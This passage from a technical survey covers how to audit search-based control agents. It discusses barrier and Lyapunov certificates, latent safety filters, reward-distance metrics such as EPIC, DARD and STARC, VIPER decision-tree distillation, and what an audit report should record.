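where α is a positive constant. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of B.) The inequality means that some action always keeps B from falling too fast. A control Lyapunov function V is about reaching a goal instead. It is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and Liu, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verified Physics-Informed Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, require that everywhere except at the goal

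min over u of dV/dt < 0

Suppose a planner starts where B is at least zero and chooses only actions for which dB/dt ≥ −αB. At time t, B is at least B(0)e^(−αt), which is never negative, so the agent never enters an unsafe state. This holds for any planner, including one that picks permitted actions at random. An auditor must verify B and check that the agent enforces the inequality, but doesn't have to verify the search. The control envelopes for aircraft advisories work similarly.

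The planner also has to reduce V at a minimum rate, or it could stall before reaching the goal. If it chooses only actions for which dV/dt ≤ −ρV, where ρ is a positive constant, V shrinks towards zero at least as fast as e^(−ρt).

The wax task gives a one-dimensional example if the robot knows the temperature T and can directly set how fast it changes, u, from −1 to 2 degrees per second. Let B = 72 − T and α = 0.1. Since dB/dt = −u, the inequality becomes

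u ≤ 0.1 × (72 − T)

At 60°C the robot may warm the wax by up to 1.2 degrees per second, at 70°C by 0.2, and at 72°C not at all. Cooling is always allowed at or below 72°C, so B is a valid barrier function. If warming by 2 degrees per second at 70°C is a false optimum of the planner's score, the robot has to reject that action. With one decision per second, the gap to 72°C shrinks by at most a tenth each second. Wax that starts at 60°C is therefore no hotter than 67.8°C after ten seconds and never reaches 72°C. Without the constraint, warming at 2 degrees per second could bring it to 72°C in six seconds.

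To hold the wax at 60°C, the robot could use V = (T − 60)². Then dV/dt = 2(T − 60)u, which is negative if the robot cools wax that is too hot and warms wax that is too cold.

A sampling planner may find no permitted action among its candidates, so the agent needs a fallback. In the example, it can cool the wax. In general, it can take the action that maximises dB/dt. Because dB/dt is linear in u, a program can find this action by setting each part of u to its upper or lower limit, provided each part has its own limits.

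### Proving that a neural barrier is valid

Engineers often train a neural network as B, but training doesn't guarantee that the inequality holds in every state. Vertovec and colleagues check the inequality region by region with linear bounds, splitting regions where necessary, much as α,β-CROWN does. They must bound the network's slope and the system's motion as well as the network's output.

They proved six networks valid, including one for a pole on a cart. That system's state has four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turning. The slowest proof took 36 minutes on a consumer graphics card and required checking about 3 million regions. In one case, their method took 1.7 seconds, while a general-purpose solver needed over ten minutes.

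*Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, a 2025 paper on certifying small networks, reports that certification time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so larger states quickly become a problem. Simpler functions can be verified for larger states. Liu and colleagues verified a quadratic Lyapunov function for a chain of six masses, whose state has 12 numbers, within a second.

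*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) verifies an explicit policy instead. It proves that the policy avoids unsafe states, but only for a fixed number of steps, because proofs without a time limit have been very hard to obtain for all but the simplest dynamics. The proof covers only that policy, so retraining it requires a new proof. With a barrier function, engineers can replace the planner without a new proof, provided the new planner still obeys the inequality.

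### What a camera-based latent state lacks

The cart-pole proof relies on four things that the cooking robot doesn't have:

- The state contains everything that affects safety. A latent state built from colour images may say little about temperature.
- Engineers know the equations of motion. A learned world model only approximates them.
- A formula defines the safe states, such as keeping the cart within 2 metres of the centre. The robot has a classifier trained on examples.
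- The state is small enough to divide into regions. The latent state in the wax task has 544 numbers.

An error in the world model is manageable if engineers know its maximum size. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, prove how much such an error reduces the safety margin. In the wax example, if the model's predicted warming rate is wrong by up to 0.3 degrees per second, B could fall to −0.3/0.1 = −3, which corresponds to a temperature of 75°C. Engineers would therefore have to set the limit at 69°C. As with learned energies, the hard part is establishing the maximum error.

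Missing information is harder to deal with because the model's error may be zero. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives the example of a cart-pole whose latent state contains the pole's angle and rate of turning but not the cart's position. In two simulated runs with identical latent states throughout, one cart left the track after 1.8 seconds and the other left at the opposite end after 9 seconds. No monitor that reads only latent states and actions could tell the two runs apart.

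They prove that a latent barrier can still guarantee safety with a second margin, equal to the largest drop in true safety among real states that share a latent state. If wax at 65°C and wax at 71°C produce the same latent state, and engineers set the barrier's value for the cooler wax, the margin is 6 degrees. In the cart-pole example, the margin is infinite because the hidden cart can drift any distance.

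The team then trained 30 pairs of small encoders on a cart-pole. One encoder in each pair had an extra training term that made the cart's position recoverable from its latent state. The estimated margins left a usable safe region for 29 of the 30 encoders trained with that term, and for none of the 29 evaluable encoders trained without it. The size of the model's error didn't distinguish the two groups. These were estimates from samples, not proofs, and the encoders received the true state instead of camera images.

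### Filters that work in latent space

The filter in the wax task uses latent reachability analysis, which estimates from which latent states the robot can still avoid failure. Several groups have extended this approach:

- *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user specify what to avoid with an image while the robot is running.
- *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) treats the learned safety critic as a barrier function, so the filter can adjust an action smoothly instead of switching to a fallback.
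- *When World Models Lie* (2026) measures the world model's recent prediction errors and uses the lowest safety value within a matching range of latent states. The filter becomes more cautious as the errors grow.
- *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) calibrates a band of possible errors around each planned path and keeps the whole band within the constraints. This gives a probabilistic guarantee, and the researchers also tested the method on a real robot handling rope.
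- *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies a latent filter to a real humanoid robot avoiding obstacles.

A filter can use a learned critic in the same inequality as a verified certificate, but that doesn't verify the critic. Someone would still have to prove that the inequality holds and that the latent state contains enough information for the result to apply to the robot.

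Conformal calibration needs no such proof, but a filter can meet its guarantee and still have serious gaps. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested three filters in a simulated maze, where a ball had to avoid the walls and a randomly placed block. They calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of hazardous actions. A CEM planner proposed the ball's movements, and the ball braked whenever the filter rejected one.

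| Latent state the filter reads | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| The planner's own | 30% | 15% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| From a world model also trained on safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| From a separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 16% | 3% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

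The first two columns of results come from recorded random actions, and the others come from runs with the planner. In the planner runs, the separate encoder had a slightly different classifier, which rejected 19% of safe recorded actions.

Each of the three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, but the one that read the planner's latent state accepted 15% of those caused by the block. The camera images showed the block, but the latent state did not retain it. The researchers confirmed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. This filter never distinguished the two scenes, while the filter with the separate encoder classified both correctly in 86% of pairs. A separate encoder can recover visible details that the world model discards, but not heat, because a colour image doesn't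 record it.

The 2% bound also applies only to hazards like those in the calibration data, which came from random actions. The researchers leave a bound for the planner's own proposals to future work. The difference would matter most if engineers put the filter inside the search. If all 300 candidates were hazardous and the filter wrongly accepted each with an independent probability of 2%, the chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰, or 99.8%. Checking only the planner's final choice avoids this, but the risk still builds up if the planner tries again after every refusal. An auditor should therefore calibrate the filter on hazardous plans from the planner the robot will use, and count errors over whole runs as well as single decisions.

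## How the evaluation methods compare

The cases use eight evaluation methods. The simplest is held-out prediction error, the average error of a score or world model on recorded data left out of training. The table compares what each method requires.

| Method | Part examined | Access needed | Main cost | Clearest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prediction error | score or world model | recorded data, model outputs | one pass over the data | latent world models |
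| Probes | internal activations | weights, labelled examples | labels for each quantity | Leela |
| Landscape plots | score in one situation | score queries | exponential in the number of action dimensions | QT-Opt |
| Formal verification | score, sometimes with dynamics | weights, a written requirement | seconds to days | ACAS Xu |
| Execution after each search iteration | score and planner together | planner, simulator | one run per problem and iteration | latent world models |
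| Trained adversaries | whole agent | very many games or episodes | often 5–26% of the agent's training compute | KataGo |
| Trace explanation | one decision | search trace | storage and reading time | Leela |
| Runtime monitors | agent in operation | live sensors, internal values | false alarms | cooking robot |

The methods also differ in what their results prove.

| Method | A pass shows | A failure shows |
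|---|---|---|
| Held-out prediction error | accuracy on average, for similar data | errors on ordinary data, which may not affect the ranking of actions |
| Probes | the activations contain the quantity | this probe couldn't find it |
| Landscape plots | no false optimum at the plotted points | a false optimum, which the planner may never reach |
| Formal verification | the requirement holds throughout the stated set | a counterexample, or a badly written requirement |
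| Execution after each search iteration | longer search rarely spoiled a plan on these problems | the planner abandons good plans for bad ones |
| Trained adversaries | this attacker failed with this much compute | a real way to make the agent fail |
| Trace explanation | the explanation fits the recorded search | the stated reason didn't determine the choice |
| Runtime monitors | nothing the monitor measures looked wrong | a possible problem |

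A failure is often stronger evidence than a pass, as with the attacks on KataGo. Formal verification is the exception, because a correct proof covers every input in the stated set.

A pass is also stronger evidence when it comes from more trials. Tian and colleagues suggest trying their test on about 50 problems first, which means 1,500 executions for a planner with 30 iterations. DINO-WM's planner solved 46 problems on Push-T and lost none of them. If the problems are independent, an auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate of loss is below 6.3%, but can't rule out a rate of 3%.

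Auditors usually compute prediction error and train probes on the same kind of recorded data, so neither method would reveal a plan unlike anything in the recordings. Executing the planner's own plans therefore complements a prediction test better than a probe does.

### Comparing a learned reward with a reference

An auditor who has a trusted reward function for a task can compare a learned reward with it directly, without running a planner. Subtracting one from the other is misleading, because doubling every reward changes the difference without changing any decisions, and two rewards near zero can have opposite signs and lead to opposite behaviour.

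Another harmless change, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state and γ is the discount factor. In effect, the agent gains a bonus on entering a state and loses it on leaving. Over an endless run, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same.

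Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance that ignores shaping and positive scaling. The calculation has three steps:

1. Put each reward into a standard form, C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + the average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. The action A and the states S and S′ are independent random draws. Any shaping cancels out.
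2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen collection of transitions, called the coverage distribution.
3. Return √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The result is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. If the distance is D, a policy that is optimal for the learned reward has a regret of at most

16K‖R‖₂D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K must be large enough that neither reward's optimal policy ever makes a transition more than K times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution. The theorem assumes finite states and actions, and a version for continuous ones requires rewards that change smoothly. With uniform coverage of 100 states and four actions, K can be as high as 40,000. With that K and a γ of 0.99, the multiplier on ‖R‖₂D is 64 million, so D has to be tiny for the bound to be useful.

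Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward to defeat the method. In a maze task, their Mirage reward is correct everywhere except near one remote state, where it is higher than at the goal. Measured on data from random exploration, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, and that of a reward learned by regression was 0.036. Yet agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.5 for the regression reward. Adding expert behaviour to the data raised Mirage's distance to 0.397, because the mixed data included the remote state more often.

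EPIC combines states at random, so it evaluates the learned reward on impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting across a room. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replaced the random next states with predictions from a transition model. Their distance, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), has the same invariances and uses the standard form

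R(s, a, s′) + the average of [γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

where S′ follows from taking action A in s, and S″ from taking A in s′. Wulfe and colleagues give no regret bound. They also warn that DARD is sensitive to noise if neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards, as happens in robots that act in very short time steps. An auditor could use the agent's own world model for the predictions, but its errors would then affect the comparison.

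Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, added one more invariance. If a step pays 10 or 0 with equal probability, a reward that always pays 5 for that step ranks policies in the same way. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) treats the two as equal, while EPIC may not. One version works as follows:

1. Replace R(s, a, s′) with the average of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)] over possible next states S′. V(s) is the value of state s under some fixed policy, such as random actions.
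2. Divide the result by its overall size, which removes scaling.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

The distance d is zero exactly when the learned and true rewards rank all policies in the same order. If the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, switching from π₁ to π₂ loses at most U × d × (the range of possible true returns). For at least one such pair, the loss is at least L × d × (the same range), where U and L are positive constants. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. The proofs assume finite states and actions, and each result applies to a single environment.

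STARC's upper bound is useful for agents with small search budgets because it doesn't require either policy to be optimal. It can also apply to a critic, which implies the reward Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′). An agent that maximises the critic exactly is optimal for this reward, but if it maximises the critic only approximately, an auditor has to measure the search gap separately.

### Which distance predicts regret?

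Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. In a continuous robot-arm task, STARC ranked four altered rewards in the expected order, but its estimates were too high. For example, it gave a distance of 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, when the correct distance is 0. An auditor could use such estimates to rank rewards, but not to set a pass threshold.

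Learned rewards are a harder test. On a similar robot-arm task, Wulfe and colleagues found that EPIC rated a reward learned from preferences as slightly closer to the truth than one learned by regression. But agents trained on the preference reward scored 32.8, compared with 82.3 for the regression reward. DARD correctly rated the regression reward as closer.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports even less success for EPIC. In two sets of simulated control tasks, a reward's EPIC distance from the reference had correlations of −0.08 and +0.08 with the rank of the resulting benchmark score. But the researchers measured distance only on transitions from competent policies, and similarly narrow coverage hid the fault in Mirage.

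In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out that samples often cover very few transitions. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between states, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400. They argue that such sparse samples distort EPIC and DARD, and that STARC's value functions can take nearly as much computation as a new policy. Their alternative adds more averaging terms to the standard form.

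None of these studies measured the regret of a planner that searches each time it acts. For now, a reward distance is best used to screen out bad rewards before running tests that need more resources. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan et al., 2025) likewise notes that researchers often combine distances with tests of the resulting policy and interpretable versions of the reward.

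### Low average error and high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can have a low average error on held-out data and still produce a policy with high regret. They also prove that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret if every action in every state has some probability of appearing in the data, though the required error can be impractically small.

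Suppose an agent chooses once from 1,000 actions, the test data contain each action equally often, and the search is exact. As with a critic, the regret is then at most the error on the chosen action plus the error on the best one. Each action's error has a weight of 1/1,000 in the average, so the regret is at most 1,000 times the average error. Guaranteeing a regret below 0.5 requires an average error below 0.0005. With 10¹⁰ possible plans, the average error would have to be below 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

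A learned reward with low average error can still lead to high regret if a bad policy uses only state-action pairs that are rare in the data. If those pairs make up less than 1% of the data, a learned reward could give all of them the maximum reward and be correct everywhere else. Its average error would be less than 1% of the reward's full range, yet the bad policy would be optimal for it. Sometimes no choice of data can prevent this. If there are 101 bad policies and no two share a state-action pair, at least one policy's pairs must make up less than 1% of the data.

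Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems can persist even when training penalises departures from a trusted policy. A policy prior that keeps a search near familiar actions may reduce the risk, but an auditor shouldn't assume that it removes the risk.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found a related failure in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained a reward function together with a simulated running robot, froze the reward function, and used it to train new agents from scratch. When the original agent trained for longer between rounds of feedback, it performed better but the new agents performed worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the feedback had come to cover mostly good behaviour, which left the reward unreliable for untrained agents. Averaging five reward networks solved the problem in a small grid world. A score that works for the agent that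 produced its training data still needs testing with any new planner.

### Distilling the search into a decision tree

Engineers can also train an explicit policy to imitate the search and then verify the imitation. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, did this with decision trees, which reach an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the state. Their algorithm, VIPER, has four steps:

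1. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches. The first run uses the original agent, and later runs use the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the action that the original agent would take there.
3. Resample the states, giving each a weight equal to the value of the original agent's choice minus the value of the worst action.
4. Train a tree on the resampled states and return to step 1. At the end, keep the best tree.

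A state where the agent's choice is worth 10 and the worst action is worth 0 gets 100 times the weight of a state where those values are 5 and 4.9. The tree therefore makes most of its mistakes in states where the choice of action matters little. On the video game Pong, a tree with 769 nodes matched the original agent's perfect score, while imitation without the weights needed 7,967 nodes.

Trees are also much easier to verify than networks. For each of five Pong states, Bastani and colleagues took under three seconds to calculate how far the state could change before the tree chose another action. For a neural network, Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds on four of those states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

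In one experiment, Bastani and colleagues started with a planner that balanced a pole on a cart by optimising a 50-step plan with known equations of motion. They distilled the planner into a three-node tree with a linear formula at each leaf. Using a polynomial approximation of the equations, they proved in 3.9 seconds that the tree would restore balance if each of the four state variables started within 0.03 of its target.

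A proof or fault found in the tree may not apply to the agent it copies. In a simplified version of Pong, a verifier found that a 31-node tree could miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The original network handled that case correctly, though Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether it had other faults.

There are three ways to make the proof apply to the deployed agent:

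- Engineers can deploy the tree and discard the search, which also means losing any benefit of searching in unfamiliar situations.
- They can keep the search and use the tree as a fallback. The agent may then follow the search only if its action is certain to leave the agent in a state from which the tree is provably safe. Checking this requires reliable dynamics.
- They can prove that the tree and the search choose the same action throughout the stated set. This is usually about as hard as verifying the search itself.

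Testing for agreement isn't a substitute for proof. If the tree and the agent agree in 3,000 independently sampled states, an auditor can be 95% confident that they disagree in fewer than 0.1% of such states. But at a rate of 0.1%, there is still an 18% chance of at least one disagreement in 200 independent decisions, and a single disagreement could take the agent outside the set that the proof covers.

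*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies VIPER as a method for discrete actions and says people can't work through its deep trees by hand. Bastani and colleagues did use it to imitate a controller with continuous actions, for a simulated running robot, but the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the original controller. Their Pong tree used seven measured quantities, such as the ball's position, instead of pixels. A tree that tested the 192 numbers in LeWorldModel's latent state would be hard to connect to any requirement about the real world.

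### How the cases differ

The agents differ in four ways that determine which methods an auditor can use.

| Agent | Actions | Dynamics | Policy prior | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | five | known | none | exact |
| QT-Opt | mostly continuous | not modelled | none | 128 candidates |
| Implicit Behavioral Cloning | continuous | not modelled | none | several rounds of sampling |
| Leela and KataGo | finite | known | yes | adjustable |
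| MuZero | finite | learned | yes | adjustable |
| LeWorldModel | continuous | learned | none | 9,000 plans |
| Cooking robot | continuous | learned | none, but a fallback policy | checks proposed actions |

When an agent chooses from a short list of actions, an auditor can record every action and its score, and a verifier can compare the scores directly. If the actions are continuous, a plot shows only part of the score function, and exact methods are practical mainly for small critics or critics with a special form. Even VIPER's weights become harder to compute, because finding the worst action requires a separate search.

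When the dynamics are known, an auditor can check where a plan leads without trusting a learned model, and can prove properties of a whole flight or game. For an agent with learned dynamics, an auditor should compare the predicted outcomes with the actual ones, which requires a simulator or supervised trials. QT-Opt and Implicit Behavioral Cloning do not predict future states, so an auditor can only execute their actions and observe the results.

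A policy prior gives an auditor a baseline for measuring what the search adds. It also reduces the compute needed to train an adversary, which can use the prior to predict the agent's replies, as in the attacks on KataGo. Without a prior, the auditor has one fewer network to examine but has to choose a baseline, such as random actions or a much smaller search.

If engineers fix the search budget, the auditor can test the agent at that budget. If the budget is adjustable, the auditor needs to test the smallest and largest settings and several in between, because DINO-WM's success rate on Wall was highest partway through the search.

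### What an audit report must record

Yin and colleagues show why a report has to describe the planner as carefully as the model. They divide an agent's failure rate into two parts:

failure rate = model error + search error

Model error is the lowest failure rate that any planner could achieve with the same model, cost function and budget, and search error is the rest of the failure rate. Nobody can test every planner, but any improvement from a better one is a lower bound on search error. Across nine combinations of model and task, replacing the planner reduced failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. At least 55% of the original failures were therefore search errors, or at least 38% after allowing for chance. On the Wall task, replacing DINO-WM's predictor with that of a newer model prevented only 2 of 13 failures, far fewer than changing the planner did.

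The replanning schedule also affects the result. On two navigation tasks, the released planner left 179 of 600 episodes unsolved after one round of planning and 33 after three. The definition of success can change the result too. In 18 of one model's 34 failures on Push-T, the robot put the block in place but its pusher ended in the wrong position.

A report that others can reproduce should record at least the following:

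- Weights: the exact version of every network, including image networks, safety classifiers and fallback policies, together with the constants that normalise their inputs.
- Planner: the code, the starting distribution, the number of elites and the rule for returning a plan. Small details count. In *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, for example, the first candidate in each iteration is always the current mean.
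- Budget: the number of candidates and iterations, the length of each plan and the number of steps executed before replanning. *Beyond Action Prediction* uses the same settings for all its CEM comparisons. If an agent stops searching after a fixed time, the report should give the number of candidates it actually scored, since that depends on the hardware.
- Random seed: the seed for each decision, plus any plan left over from the previous search. Estimating a failure rate requires many seeds.
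- Constraints: action limits, filter thresholds, fallback rules and any correction after the search. The planner in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* adjusts its final plan to satisfy the control limits, so the robot may execute an action that the search never scored.
- Test conditions: the starting states, the goals and their source, the definition of success, and the number of failures as well as the success rate.

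A second team can check the record by replaying some decisions. Even with the same seed, GPUs may add numbers in a different order and produce slightly different scores, which can change the choice between two nearly equal candidates. The report should include the search trace for a sample of decisions so the second team can find the first score that differs.
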